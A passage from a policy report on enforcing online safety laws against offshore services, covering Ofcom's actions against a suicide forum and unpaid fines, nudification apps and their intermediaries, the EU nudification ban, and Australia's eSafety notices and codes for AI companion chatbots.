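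In *Rep. Warren Davidson Introduces the HOMEFRONT Act*, Byrne (2026) describes HOMEFRONT as more aggressive than GRANITE. A company that won its case under HOMEFRONT could receive $25,000 in damages plus legal fees. The bill would bar American officials from helping a foreign government investigate protected speech, and nobody in the United States could be extradited over it. However, it defines a foreign order as one issued by a foreign court. Ofcom is a regulator, so Byrne wants Congress to widen the definition. Under GRANITE, by contrast, a company could sue as soon as it received a foreign regulator's demand.

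The Free Speech Union's *Republican congressman and Trump ally introduces bill to exempt US websites* predicts that Rulli's version will not become law but that similar proposals could move forward. Even if Congress passed one, British internet providers could still block an American site. A British order against an American card network or app store would be more complicated, because HOMEFRONT, as drafted, might let that company sue in the United States. The company would still have a strong reason to obey, since it would have a large British business to protect. The bill would protect only American companies and individuals, so a companion chatbot company in Hong Kong or Cyprus could not use it.

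### The suicide forum

Ofcom opened its first investigation under the Act into the suicide forum on 9 April 2025. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, has linked the forum to more than 130 deaths in Britain, and several coroners have cited it in their reports.

On 1 July 2025 the forum began geo-blocking British visitors. At first, the page they saw promoted ways to get round the block, but the forum removed this material after Ofcom objected. Ofcom lets a foreign provider block British users instead of making its service safe, as long as the provider maintains the block and doesn't help people evade it. Ofcom therefore switched to monitoring the forum.

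The block was incomplete. Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025) records that Samaritans, a British crisis helpline charity, found a mirror site in early November that opened from British internet addresses. It went offline within days. Ofcom also found that registered British users could still log in to the forum without a VPN. This access gave the forum enough of a link with Britain to remain subject to the Act.

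On 13 May 2026, Ofcom fined the provider £950,000 and gave it until 28 May to make changes such as moderating posts and handling complaints properly. *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement* (Antoniou, 2026) notes that Ofcom had evidence that the provider itself had pinned or reposted some of the illegal material, and that Ofcom called the breaches "serious and deliberate". Ofcom also said it was preparing to ask a court for business disruption measures if the provider did not comply.

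The forum then closed the login route. Ofcom knew that a very small number of registered users could still get in without a VPN, but it attributed this to technical causes unrelated to how the provider had set up the block. On 20 July, Ofcom (2026) announced that it had exhausted its legal options. It could not identify any further change that would materially reduce British access without affecting users elsewhere, and the Act does not let it regulate a service's worldwide use. Without a continuing breach, it could not apply for a blocking order.

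Ofcom had considered a "conditional order", which would take effect automatically if the forum removed its geo-block, but the Act provides no way to obtain one. The provider could not be prosecuted either because, as Antoniou explains, a fine rules out criminal proceedings over the same breaches. The US-based provider missed its 12 June deadline to pay.

Campaigners condemned the outcome, according to *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits* (Figueiredo, 2026). Their reaction is understandable, because the case had taken 15 months and the provider can remove the geo-block whenever it likes, in which case Ofcom would have to act again.

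Outside the court process, major search engines removed links to the forum after the investigation. Ofcom also told internet providers that its net neutrality guidance, which limits their freedom to treat websites differently, doesn't prevent them from including suicide material in their content filters. Removing the search links could matter more than the geo-block for someone who has never heard of the forum, because a VPN doesn't restore those links.

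### Fines that Ofcom cannot collect

In August, Ofcom said that by the end of June it had fined nine companies with a foreign or unstated base a total of £6.1 million, but it withheld the amount they had paid, citing confidentiality law (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

In a letter to a House of Lords committee on 6 October, Oliver Griffiths, who leads Ofcom's online safety work, reported 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2 per cent of the amount fined. Ofcom has kept issuing fines since. Ferguson (2026), in *Ofcom issues a further £875,000 of fines to four porn companies*, reported the latest on 30 November.

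If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment for the debt and send bailiffs to seize those assets. If the assets are abroad, Ofcom may first need private investigators or foreign police to find out who owns the company and where its money is, and then a foreign court that will recognise the British judgment. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026) adds that some providers have deliberately incorporated in places where company registers disclose very little.

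The low collection rate partly reflects whom Ofcom chose to pursue. Griffiths wrote that early enforcement had focused on small, risky services, mostly overseas, and expected large companies to be more likely to pay. They may well be, but that doesn't help Ofcom collect fines from small companion services based abroad.

Ofcom also can't use business disruption measures to collect a debt. Section 144 does mention unpaid fines, but only in cases where the original breach is continuing. AVS could therefore add age checks, leave its fine unpaid and keep its British visitors without risking a block for the debt. Griffiths suggested several changes for the committee to consider:

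- Ofcom could obtain an order without showing a continuing breach. This would allow the conditional order it wanted against the suicide forum, ready for use if the geo-block came down.
- Ofcom could obtain an order for non-payment alone. This would put real pressure on a company like AVS, which would have to pay or lose its British audience. It would put very little on a service that has already left. A large enough fine might also persuade a company to leave Britain when it would otherwise have added age checks.
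- Interim orders, which a court can make before an investigation ends, would be easier to get. Ofcom currently needs almost as much evidence as for a full order. Under the proposal, reasonable suspicion would be enough if the case was urgent and there was a risk of serious harm to the public interest.
- The law would make clear that Ofcom can get "dynamic orders", which it could extend to mirror sites without returning to court. Australia's experience with casinos suggests that this would save a lot of time.
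- Ofcom could itself order a provider to take temporary action in an emergency. This would be faster than going to court, but a provider like 4chan would presumably ignore it.

Under Griffiths's proposal, a court would still decide whether to block a site, and the emergency power would apply only to the provider. Byrne overstates this in expecting Ofcom to seek "more or less unilateral censorship powers" to block foreign sites. But an order based on suspicion could cut people off from lawful discussion before anyone had established a breach. That risk is greater for a general forum like 4chan than for a site devoted to illegal material.

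### Whether leaving counts as obeying

On 20 October, a House of Commons committee questioned Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, about the unpaid fines. She accepted that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would reach a point where it "won't be able to recover that money". According to the political website Guido Fawkes, quoted in Tsai's *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (2026), Dawes said that nine fines were unpaid, four of the sites had geo-blocked Britain, and three were still running unchanged. Guido Fawkes counted eleven fines, whereas Griffiths had counted eleven providers.

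Byrne and Guido Fawkes both called this an admission of defeat, which is fair as a description of Ofcom's debt collection. But if the reported figures are right, about six of the nine companies that didn't pay had either left Britain or changed their sites. AVS and Youngtek, which both added age checks, must be among the nine, because each owed more than the £135,000 that Ofcom had collected in total.

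Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, made a similar case at the hearing, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). He said the aim was better outcomes for citizens, not a "scorecard" of days in court. Ofcom naturally prefers a measure on which it does well, but it may still be the right one, because the Act exists to protect people in Britain and fines are a means of doing so.

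Many services respond before Ofcom fines them. In *Seven harmful-content sites block UK access following Ofcom scrutiny*, Howse (2026) reported in August that, among sites hosting material about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and graphic violence, seven blocked UK access, two added age checks, and three ignored Ofcom and received warning letters. In *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (2026), Ofcom calls these changes a direct result of its work, which is plausible because they came after it contacted the sites.

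Ofcom's American critics provide similar evidence. By April 2026, Ofcom had sent 197 information notices to businesses with American addresses, and the Office of Rep. Warren Davidson (2026) said that almost all of them had "quietly complied". Byrne says that only four sites refused, all of them Byrne's clients. Both want Congress to act, so they have reason to emphasise how many American businesses give in. Answering a notice is also much cheaper than redesigning a service. Still, these numbers suggest that foreign companies don't simply ignore a regulator that can't seize their money.

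How much a geo-block achieves depends on the service and its users. *UK online safety watchdog's pragmatic enforcement stance leaves room for doubt* (Figueiredo, 2025) reported that in October 2025 Ofcom closed investigations into four file-sharing services suspected of hosting child sexual abuse material after they blocked Britain. Critics said that users could easily get round the blocks, and Ofcom itself said that geo-blocking was not a complete solution. A block probably keeps out a teenager who comes across the suicide forum by chance. It does less for a member who visits every night and is willing to install a VPN, and that member may be in more danger. Ofcom has not published figures on how many British people still use the forum, so its claim to have shut out the "vast majority" of users in Britain applies only to those without a VPN.

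The long delay is the best support for the view that rules can't be enforced against offshore providers. The suicide forum left a login route open to British members for more than ten months after first announcing a block, and closed it only when Ofcom was preparing to go to court. A provider that doesn't intend to pay a fine loses very little by waiting until then. The threat of a court order evidently influenced the forum more than the fine did.

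Ofcom does not appear to have obtained a business disruption order yet. In mid-2026, Linklaters wrote that Ofcom had threatened to use the powers against 4chan and was preparing to use them against the suicide forum. Griffiths mentioned no orders when he proposed in October to strengthen the powers. The legal problem that ended the suicide forum case would not prevent an application against 4chan as long as 4chan stays open to British users without age checks. A court would still have to decide whether blocking a site with so much lawful speech was proportionate.

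Britain's piracy blocks sharply reduced visits to the sites they covered, so a British block on 4chan would probably remove a large share of its British audience, which Ofcom says is its second largest after the American one. Some users would certainly get round the block. Byrne goes further, saying that VPNs would easily defeat it and that 4chan has already "priced in" a block.

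## Nudification apps: app stores, advertising and hosting

Nudification apps use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude picture or a short pornographic video. The user uploads a photo, perhaps from a classmate's Instagram account, and gets the result in seconds. Most victims are women and girls.

These apps are the closest precedent for small companion chatbot services. A few people can build one from an image model that anyone can download, and run it cheaply. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, found that ten leading sites all operated in much the same way, offering a few free images and then selling credits, with no age verification. The companies are often obscure. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) traced one of the busiest sites to company registrations in Belize and England,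 including one at a residential address in Norwich. The site's terms of service specified Estonian law.

Some teenagers also use nudification apps. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, and about 2 per cent admitted making a fake nude of someone. Most of that very small group said they got the tool from an app store.

Nudification apps are easier to suppress than companion chatbots, which are usually lawful for adults. Making a sexual image of a real person without consent is now a crime in Britain and many other places, so an app store or payment company can refuse all nudification apps.

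### Undress.cc leaves Britain

Ofcom began investigating Itai Tech, which runs the site Undress.cc, on 9 May 2025 because the site didn't appear to have effective age checks. Itai Tech soon blocked visitors with British internet addresses, but it didn't answer a formal request for information until after Ofcom's provisional decision in September. On 20 November, Ofcom (2025) fined it £50,000 over the age checks, taking the early block into account, and £5,000 for failing to answer on time.

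Itai Tech paid the fine. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) records that the regulator closed the case on 15 January 2026, made no finding on continuing compliance and promised to keep monitoring the block. There is therefore no official finding on whether the block has held.

Itai Tech must be one of the two companies that had paid Ofcom by October 2026, and its £55,000 was a large part of the £135,000 collected. The payment is weak evidence that offshore companies pay, because Itai Tech appears to have been registered in Britain, where Ofcom could have pursued it for the debt.

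The effect on British users was probably small. Ofcom had removed one site, and on 1 April 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could apparently still reach 163 nudification sites from Britain. Two of them verified age, 61 asked visitors to click a button saying they were adults, and the other 100 did neither. The Crime and Policing Act, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026, goes beyond age checks by making it an offence to supply a nudification tool.

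### What Apple and Google removed

Apple and Google both prohibit apps that undress people, but they have enforced the ban mostly when outsiders complained. *AI nudifiers pivot to video*, from Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found in 2025 that ten nudifiers had a presence on mainstream platforms, including the two app stores.

In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, released a larger audit, *Broken Promises*. Its researchers searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and tested dozens of apps on AI-generated pictures of fictional women. They found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could strip a woman or put her in a bikini or similar clothing. Thirty-eight were in both stores, making 64 different apps. An analytics firm estimated that people had downloaded them 705 million times and spent $117 million on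 them. But many were general video generators or face-swapping apps, and most of their users had presumably never used them to undress anyone.

Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps, and Google removed 31. Apple later restored two after revisions, according to Particle.news' *Apple and Google Begin Removing AI ‘Nudify’ Apps*.

The Tech Transparency Project repeated the exercise in April. Ticong (2026) reported in *Apple, Google Face Scrutiny as 'Nudify' Apps Hit 483M Downloads* that the stores' search tools were helping people find the apps. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reported that Apple's store suggested "image to video ai nsfw" when a researcher typed "AI NS". Thirty-one of the apps had age ratings suitable for minors. Apple removed 15 apps this time and Google removed seven. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found numerous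 apps through searches in March, but the same searches found none by June. This is progress, but a search for "undress" would miss a photo editor that can undress people in images but has a blander description.

An app store can remove an app's listing, correct its age rating, or stop the developer from taking payments through the app. Removing the listing stops new installations and updates, although copies already on phones may keep working. Parental controls rely on age ratings, but the ratings in the January audit were poor because they depend on information from developers. Apple's store rated DreamFace, which produced a topless video of a test subject, as suitable for nine-year-olds.

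Some developers responded quickly once they risked losing their place in the stores. Bizo Mobile, a Polish company, updated its Android app to block nude images and said it was working on the iPhone version. Facetrix removed or restricted its lingerie and bikini templates. The developers of DreamFace and several other apps didn't reply. The developer of a companion app with paying subscribers would also have good reason to change its app to stay in the stores.

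App stores are more cautious about removing large companies' apps. In January 2026, X users were using Grok, X's built-in chatbot, to digitally undress women and children in photographs. Three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps. Neither company did, and X itself restricted the feature under pressure from regulators and the public.

### Reaching the same service through a browser

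Removing an app doesn't affect the website behind it. ClothOff, one of the best-known nudifiers, lost its place in the big app stores but continued on the web and through a Telegram bot, an automated account that users message in the chat app. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 181 nudification websites, which together averaged 40 million visitors a month, and at least 36 Telegram bots.

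Apple and Google still handle some of the money. Many bots take payment in Telegram Stars, a currency that users can buy through either company's app store. Apple and Google process an ordinary purchase from Telegram and have no obvious way to know that the buyer will spend the Stars on fake nudes.

The study also shows how people reached the ten busiest websites between December 2025 and February 2026, and therefore which intermediaries could make those sites harder to find.

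| Route to the site | Share of visits | Who could restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Typed address, bookmark or similar | 52.5% | Internet providers, domain registrars |
| Unpaid search results | 25.0% | Search engines |
| Links from other websites | 16.1% | The linking sites |
| Social media | 3.6% | Social media platforms |
| Display advertising | 2.7% | Advertising networks |

Advertising probably matters more than its share of traffic suggests, because someone who finds a site through an advert may type in its address next time. Meta prohibits adverts for nudifiers on Facebook and Instagram. In June 2025 it filed a case in Hong Kong against Joy Timeline, the local company behind a group of apps called CrushAI, after the company had repeatedly got round its advertising checks. Because Meta is a private company and was enforcing its own terms, it didn't face the objection that courts raise to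 collecting another country's fines.

The adverts continued, and Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted at least 9,156 of them on Meta's platforms from 10 September 2025. They promoted 11 tools and brought Indicator's total for the year to more than 25,000. Advertisers could easily replace a banned page. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found pages with stock or AI-generated profile pictures running identical text. Nudifiers also pay commission to people who bring in customers, at up to 40 per cent of revenue in one case, which is about the same rate as the spam pharmacies paid. These promoters can still post videos and links if paid adverts are stopped.

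Search engines have done less than AI chatbots to keep people away from nudifiers. Google, Bing and Yahoo all returned links to them on the first page of results. Researchers also asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Grok, for a list of nudifiers, and all six refused.

A site can still appear in search results after authorities have shut it down. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites associated with sexual deepfakes and leaked or intrusive images for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. For 26 members, Google still returned results from domains that authorities had seized. Those results no longer led to working sites, but searches for 22 members' names returned live "gateway" pages, which put a politician's biography or portrait beside a link to a nudifier. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove every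 result for a domain once authorities have seized it.

### Hosting, sign-in and payment

Most nudification websites rely on a few large technology suppliers. Cloudflare, an American company that relays traffic between websites and visitors and protects sites from attack, served 104 of the 181 sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue study. Vercel, a hosting company, served another 28, and Namecheap registered 65 of the domains. There were also fewer operators than websites. Among the 28 sites that researchers examined closely, matching browser-tab icons alone pointed to at least 12 groups of sites under common control.

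If Cloudflare and Vercel refused these customers, nearly three-quarters of the sites would need a new supplier. The sites might find one quickly because their software is easy to move, and a site that loses Cloudflare still has its own server. The researchers therefore think suppliers would have to act together and keep doing so. The researchers found no sign that the suppliers knew what these customers were doing. But Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* had reported in 2025 that Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to serve 62 of 85 nudifiers, so the suppliers had reason to check what their customers were doing.

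Losing a supplier can occasionally force a site to close. MrDeepFakes, then the largest website for deepfake pornography, closed in May 2025 and blamed the loss of a critical service provider and a loss of data.

Google's sign-in button appeared on 53 of Indicator's 85 sites. It lets visitors open an account without creating a password, and it makes a dubious site look more respectable. In 2024, after *Wired* asked about nudifiers using such buttons, Apple and Discord cut off the developers responsible. Yet late in 2025, six of the ten leading sites still accepted Google logins. A site without the button can ask for an email address instead, so removing it would mainly put off impatient or nervous customers.

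Payments are harder to trace than they were for the pharmacies. An automated scan of the 181 sites found the names of Square, Stripe and PayPal on dozens of them, but the researchers didn't check whether the payments worked, and some matches for "Square" may refer to the shape of a picture. When they followed payments on the 28 selected sites, they found that card options led to intermediaries that take the customer's card payment and send the site cryptocurrency. A test purchase might therefore identify the intermediary's bank but not the nudifier's, and a regulator would have to persuade the intermediary to drop the site.

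One site with more than a million visitors a month accepted 12 cryptocurrencies. It also used a public Google form to recruit "dealers", who would take customers' money in their personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Cash App, then pass it on. The site advertised that dealers could earn $1,000 to $5,000 a month. Such a clumsy arrangement suggests that at least some nudifiers now find it difficult to take ordinary card payments.

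None of this had reduced traffic to the leading sites by late 2025. The ten sites that Indicator followed received more than 10 million visits that October, 4 per cent more than six months earlier. But the pressure had been sporadic, so the figure is weak evidence of how coordinated action by suppliers would affect traffic.

### Results in San Francisco and Australia

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification sites that had received more than 200 million visits in six months. The defendants included Itai Tech and other American, British and Estonian companies. By mid-2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. Briver, an American company, settled for $100,000 and agreed to a permanent injunction.

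Ten out of 16 is a good result for a city government, although some operators may have continued at new addresses.

In September 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, warned a British company whose nudifiers received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. People had used these services to make sexual images of Australian school students. The company faced penalties of up to A$49.5 million, and in November it withdrew three services from Australia. The regulator's industry codes also place duties on app stores and search engines, but in this case threatening the foreign provider directly was enough. It may have helped that the company was in Britain, where the public and the authorities were turning against nudifiers.

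### The European ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added nudification to the practices that the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, prohibits. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material.

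The ban applies if a provider offers a system intended to make this material. It also applies if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant technical modification and the provider hasn't added reasonable safeguards. This second condition could cover a general photo editor, such as Bizo Mobile's before its update. The ban doesn't cover an app that only puts women in bikinis, so some of the apps in the January audit would remain lawful under it.

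The AI Act also bars businesses from using an AI system to make such images. It generally exempts people acting privately, so a teenager who makes one of a classmate would fall under national criminal law instead.

The Act covers any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small businesses. A small nudification app provider with an annual turnover of €1 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €70,000, and even that would be difficult to collect if it were based in Belize.

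The power to cut off access is more useful against such a company. The main enforcers are national market surveillance authorities, which take unsafe products off sale. Under a 2019 EU regulation, they can order content removed from a website if nothing else would eliminate a serious risk. If the operator refuses, they can require internet companies to restrict access. The European Commission's AI Office has equivalent powers over the systems it supervises, which include AI built into the largest platforms, such as Grok on X.

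The ban puts no direct duty on app stores, hosts or payment companies. An authority can still notify an app store that an app is illegal, and a store that leaves it up risks losing its legal protection as an intermediary. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to require stores, payment firms, hosts and registrars to check their customers. They doubt that duties on operators will be enough, and say authorities can rarely enforce the existing EU data protection rule requiring many foreign companies to appoint a representative in the Union.

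Nobody yet knows how vigorously the authorities will enforce the ban. Before it took effect, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that practical arrangements were "not yet fully defined at the EU level" (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*). The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026), so the authorities will have to begin without a final version.

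Some companion services could fall under the ban because they generate pictures or speech as well as text. A provider would be at risk if a user could upload a classmate's photo as a character's face and then ask for nudes, or clone the classmate's voice for sexual audio. The ban covers images, video and audio but not text, so written sexual role-play between a chatbot and a child would not break it.

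## Australia and four companion services

On 16 October 2025 Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent legal notices to four companion services: Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. All four are run by foreign companies. Character.AI, which is Californian, is by far the most popular of the four with Australian children, and it filters out explicit material. Chai and Chub AI let users turn it on, while Nomi let them shape a companion's backstory, appearance and boundaries. By March 2026 three of the four had changed what Australians could do on their services, and Nomi had promised to.

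### A penalty for not answering

The notices relied on the Basic Online Safety Expectations, the Australian government's statement of what online services should do to protect users. According to MinterEllison's *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies*, one core expectation is that providers take reasonable steps to keep children away from pornography and similar material, including by checking ages and assessing risks to children. A company that falls short of the expectations faces bad publicity but no fine. But when eSafety announced the notices, it warned that a company risks penalties of up to A$825,000 a day if it fails to comply with a notice asking how it meets the expectations.

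This makes the power easy to use against a foreign company, because eSafety only has to prove that the company didn't answer properly. Collecting the penalty would be much harder, as Ofcom's experience shows. All four companies answered anyway, even Chub AI, which had already blocked Australian users.

The questions covered July to September 2025. eSafety asked how each company checked ages, enforced its terms of service, staffed its safety work, and filtered users' messages and the chatbots' replies. It also asked which AI models the companies used, what data had gone into them, and whether anyone had tried to provoke them into harmful replies, a practice called red-teaming.

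### What the companies disclosed

eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* (March 2026) reports that none of the four services had robust age assurance. They relied on the age a user typed in or on app store ratings. Apple's ratings kept a child out only if a parent had switched on parental controls. Chai took no action even when it discovered a user was below its minimum age.

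Nomi had seven employees, none assigned specifically to safety. Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff either. Chai reported the equivalent of 6.5 safety staff, including engineers who spent up to 40 per cent of their time on safety. Character.AI had 37 safety staff, of whom 16 were moderators.

eSafety found that Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to a support service when their messages mentioned self-harm. Chub AI did not check for such messages. Chai told eSafety that it passed them to a separate model that offered "resources and de-escalation", which is hard to reconcile with eSafety's finding.

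The companies' checks on content varied just as widely:

- Character.AI screened both messages and replies on all its relevant models.
- Chai screened replies on the models it hosted, but an outside partner hosted one of its models and checked only what users typed.
- Nomi did not check messages for pornography or self-harm on half of its models, including its own proprietary one. It did not check replies for new child abuse material on half of them either.
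- Chub AI did not check replies on any model. It chose models that it believed were less likely to produce adult content and left it at that. Its only filter for new child abuse material in messages was a list of banned words and phrases, which it applied to just over half of its models.

eSafety did not test any of these answers. The admitted gaps are probably real, because a company has little reason to invent a failing, but the claimed safeguards deserve more doubt. Chub AI had no error rates for its filters, and Nomi had stopped recording them. In November 2026 the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, argued that companies' assurances were not enough and that regulators needed powers to examine AI systems themselves, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

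### Four ways to respond

| Service | Children aged 10 to 17 who had ever used it | Dedicated safety staff, September 2025 | Change by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 5% | 37 | Added age checks and removed chat for under-18s |
| Chai | 1% | 6.5 | Limited chat to paying subscribers |
| Chub AI | 0.4% | 0 | Geo-blocked Australia |
| Nomi | 0.3% | 0 | Promised further age checks |

Character.AI made the most thorough change. Users it identifies as minors can no longer hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Inman Grant singled the company out for "taking important steps", as Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids* reported. But Character.AI used to offer minors a version with stricter filters, fewer characters and a notification after an hour's use. Now a teenager who wants to chat has to pass as an adult, and one who succeeds gets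 the adult version. How much this matters depends on how often its age check fails, which the company hasn't published for Australia.

Chai stopped offering free access in Australia on 8 March 2026. Australians can still download the app, but they must subscribe before they can chat. This will stop many children who have no card of their own, and it may alert a parent who reads the bill. But the service has no robust age check, so a 16-year-old with a debit card or an app store gift card could still subscribe and use it.

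Chub AI's geo-block keeps out everyone in Australia who doesn't use a VPN, and the company had already advised some users there to use one. When it blocked its explicit companions in Australia in July 2025, people who searched for some companions saw a message that the law restricted the content, with the words "Please use a VPN". Users who followed that advice would have noticed little change when Chub AI blocked the whole country on 1 October.

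Nomi's promise did not by itself limit children's access. The one change the company had made to the product was a hidden instruction for every companion to reject child abuse material and encouragement of self-harm.

eSafety presented the improvements as following from its notices, but the dates give the notices less credit. Chub AI left 15 days before eSafety sent its notice, though earlier contact with the regulator may have influenced it. Chai ended free access the day before new Australian rules took effect. Character.AI announced in late October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for minors, which was soon after the notice, but American families were also suing it over children's deaths. The notices probably added to the pressure on these companies without being the main cause of any of the changes.

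It is also unclear how well the changes have lasted. Chub AI's website was still unavailable in Australia in March 2026, five months after the block began, but the other companies' changes were only weeks old by then. eSafety does not appear to have published a follow-up on any of the four, and nobody outside Nomi can say with confidence whether the company kept its promise.

### One popular service and many small ones

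The usage figures in the table come from a survey of 1,950 children, published in full in August in *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026). Eight per cent of the children had used a companion at some point, from which eSafety estimated that about 200,000 children nationally had done so. Four per cent had used one in the previous four weeks.

Five of those eight percentage points involved Character.AI, so that company alone could change access for most children who had ever tried a companion. This helps a regulator with limited staff. The shares for Chub AI and Nomi correspond to about eight and six children in the sample, too few to show which is more popular.

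The survey also suggests that roughly 30,000 to 75,000 children had used only companions outside the four services covered by eSafety's notices. The shares for the four services add up to 6.7 per cent, but some children will have used more than one. If none had, 1.3 per cent of all children had used only other companions. If everyone who had tried Chai, Chub AI or Nomi had also tried Character.AI, the figure would be 3 per cent.

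This concentration could disappear quickly. About 125,000 children had used Character.AI, and if a tenth of them moved to Chub AI, they would outnumber all the children who had ever used Chub AI. Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff.

The survey can't show whether this has happened. Fieldwork ran from 2 February to 4 March 2026, according to eSafety's summary of *Talking to machines*, so it ended days before the new rules began. Chub AI had already left and Character.AI was making its changes around then, but asking whether a child has *ever* used a service counts old use as well as new. Repeating the four-week question for each service would be a much better test of displacement.

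For some children who lose access to Character.AI, the easiest replacement may be a general assistant already on their phone. eSafety's *From homework to heartache* noted that many children already ask assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for reassurance or talk to them about personal problems. Among children who had used an assistant or a companion chatbot, 22 per cent had discussed their feelings or difficulties with one. Switching to an assistant would still be a kind of displacement, but to a large company that the regulator can pressure. It wouldn't necessarily be safer, since ChatGPT has also figured in lawsuits over suicides.

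### The codes of March 2026

The Age-Restricted Material Codes are enforceable, unlike the expectations behind the notices. Industry associations drafted the codes and eSafety registered them. During drafting, eSafety asked the industry to strengthen several provisions, and the measures on companion chatbots were a main concern. Most of the codes took effect on 9 March 2026.

Australia's rules restrict children's access to pornography, high-impact violence, and material that encourages self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. eSafety's definition of pornography includes explicit text, so the rules cover text-only companion services, unlike the European ban on nudification. A provider first assesses how likely its chatbot is to produce restricted material. If the risk is high, it must check ages before giving access. If the risk is medium, it can instead add safeguards that stop the chatbot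 producing the material. Companion services must also offer information about crisis support.

eSafety normally responds to a breach by directing the provider to comply. The provider faces civil penalties, of up to A$49.5 million, only if it disobeys that direction.

The codes also cover intermediaries, which matters more for offshore providers. eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026) explains that search engines must check the ages of logged-in users and avoid immediately showing children explicit pictures in image results. They must also direct people who search for suicide or self-harm material to support services, a rule that eSafety said would begin in December 2025. App stores had until 9 September 2026 to assess their risks and work out their duties, which include age checks for apps rated 18 and over. Apple announced in February that it would introduce such checks in Australia.

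These duties leave gaps for companion services. A store checks ages only for apps with an adult rating, and the audits of nudification apps showed that those ratings can be unreliable. A service that runs in a browser avoids the store. The search duty is aimed at explicit results, so it probably wouldn't hide an ordinary-looking page advertising an AI girlfriend. To hide such a page, eSafety would need to make the search engine remove the site from its results.

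A week before the March deadline, most companion services seemed unprepared. Reuters' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026) reviewed the 50 most popular text-based AI products by asking for restricted content, reading the published policies and contacting the companies. Nine products had age checks or had announced them, 11 filtered restricted content for everyone or planned to block Australia, and the other 30 had taken no apparent steps. Three-quarters of the companion services neither had nor planned filters or age checks. One in six companion services did not publish an email address for complaints, which the code also requires.

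Among small companies, Candy AI, Pi, Kindroid and Nomi told Reuters that they planned to comply, without explaining how, and HammerAI said it would block users in Australia at first. Many firms leave compliance until the last week, so the review may understate eventual compliance. Still, a teenager leaving Character.AI that month could have chosen from many companions with no age check.

Pornography sites gave an early sign of how Australians would react to the codes. The Sizzle's *VPN downloads surge as Pornhub and porn websites restrict Australians* reported that VPN downloads jumped as the rules began. Pornhub's owner had blocked its free videos in Australia, but three of the four most visited adult sites were still admitting Australians without checking their age. This evidence doesn't show how users of companion services reacted.

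### Enforcement so far

eSafety named AI chatbots that produce sexual or other harmful material as a priority for 2026, but its first public action under the codes was against a nudification service. The provider, based in Argentina, had ignored eSafety's attempts to contact it, and Australians were visiting its site nearly 40,000 times a month. In May, eSafety (2026) gave it 14 days to introduce age checks. The text of eSafety's *Direction to comply* (2026) classes the service as high-risk generative AI and cites its failure to check ages before letting people view or generate pornography. The same rule on generating pornography would apply to a high-risk companion service.

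The Argentine company blocked Australians from that service and two related ones. Visitors could still see the landing pages, but the content was blurred and the login disabled. eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia* adds that a second provider promised to comply after receiving a direction in June. By eSafety's count, the seven most popular nudification services in Australia had by then withdrawn or taken steps to comply. They include the three that a British company withdrew in 2025, which came back under a new owner with age checks added.

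This is good evidence that a formal order can get a foreign company to act after it has ignored friendlier approaches. eSafety had threatened the Argentine provider with the A$49.5 million penalty and an order to search engines to remove its sites. The second threat was probably more credible, because eSafety could carry it out without collecting money in Argentina. But the services had been offline for only a short time when eSafety reported its success, and it gave no figures on whether their users had gone elsewhere.

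No published direction has yet named a companion service. As of 20 November 2026, eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* listed three actions under the new codes without naming any provider. The May and June entries match the two nudification cases. The third, dated 6 November, concerned a provider that had not assessed its risks and would not give eSafety its risk profile. That provider fell under the code for services such as messaging and online games.

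The third case shows a weakness in the codes. A provider's duties depend on its own risk assessment, so an offshore company can delay the expensive duties by not doing the assessment. eSafety can punish that failure separately, but this delays age checks by another round of letters.

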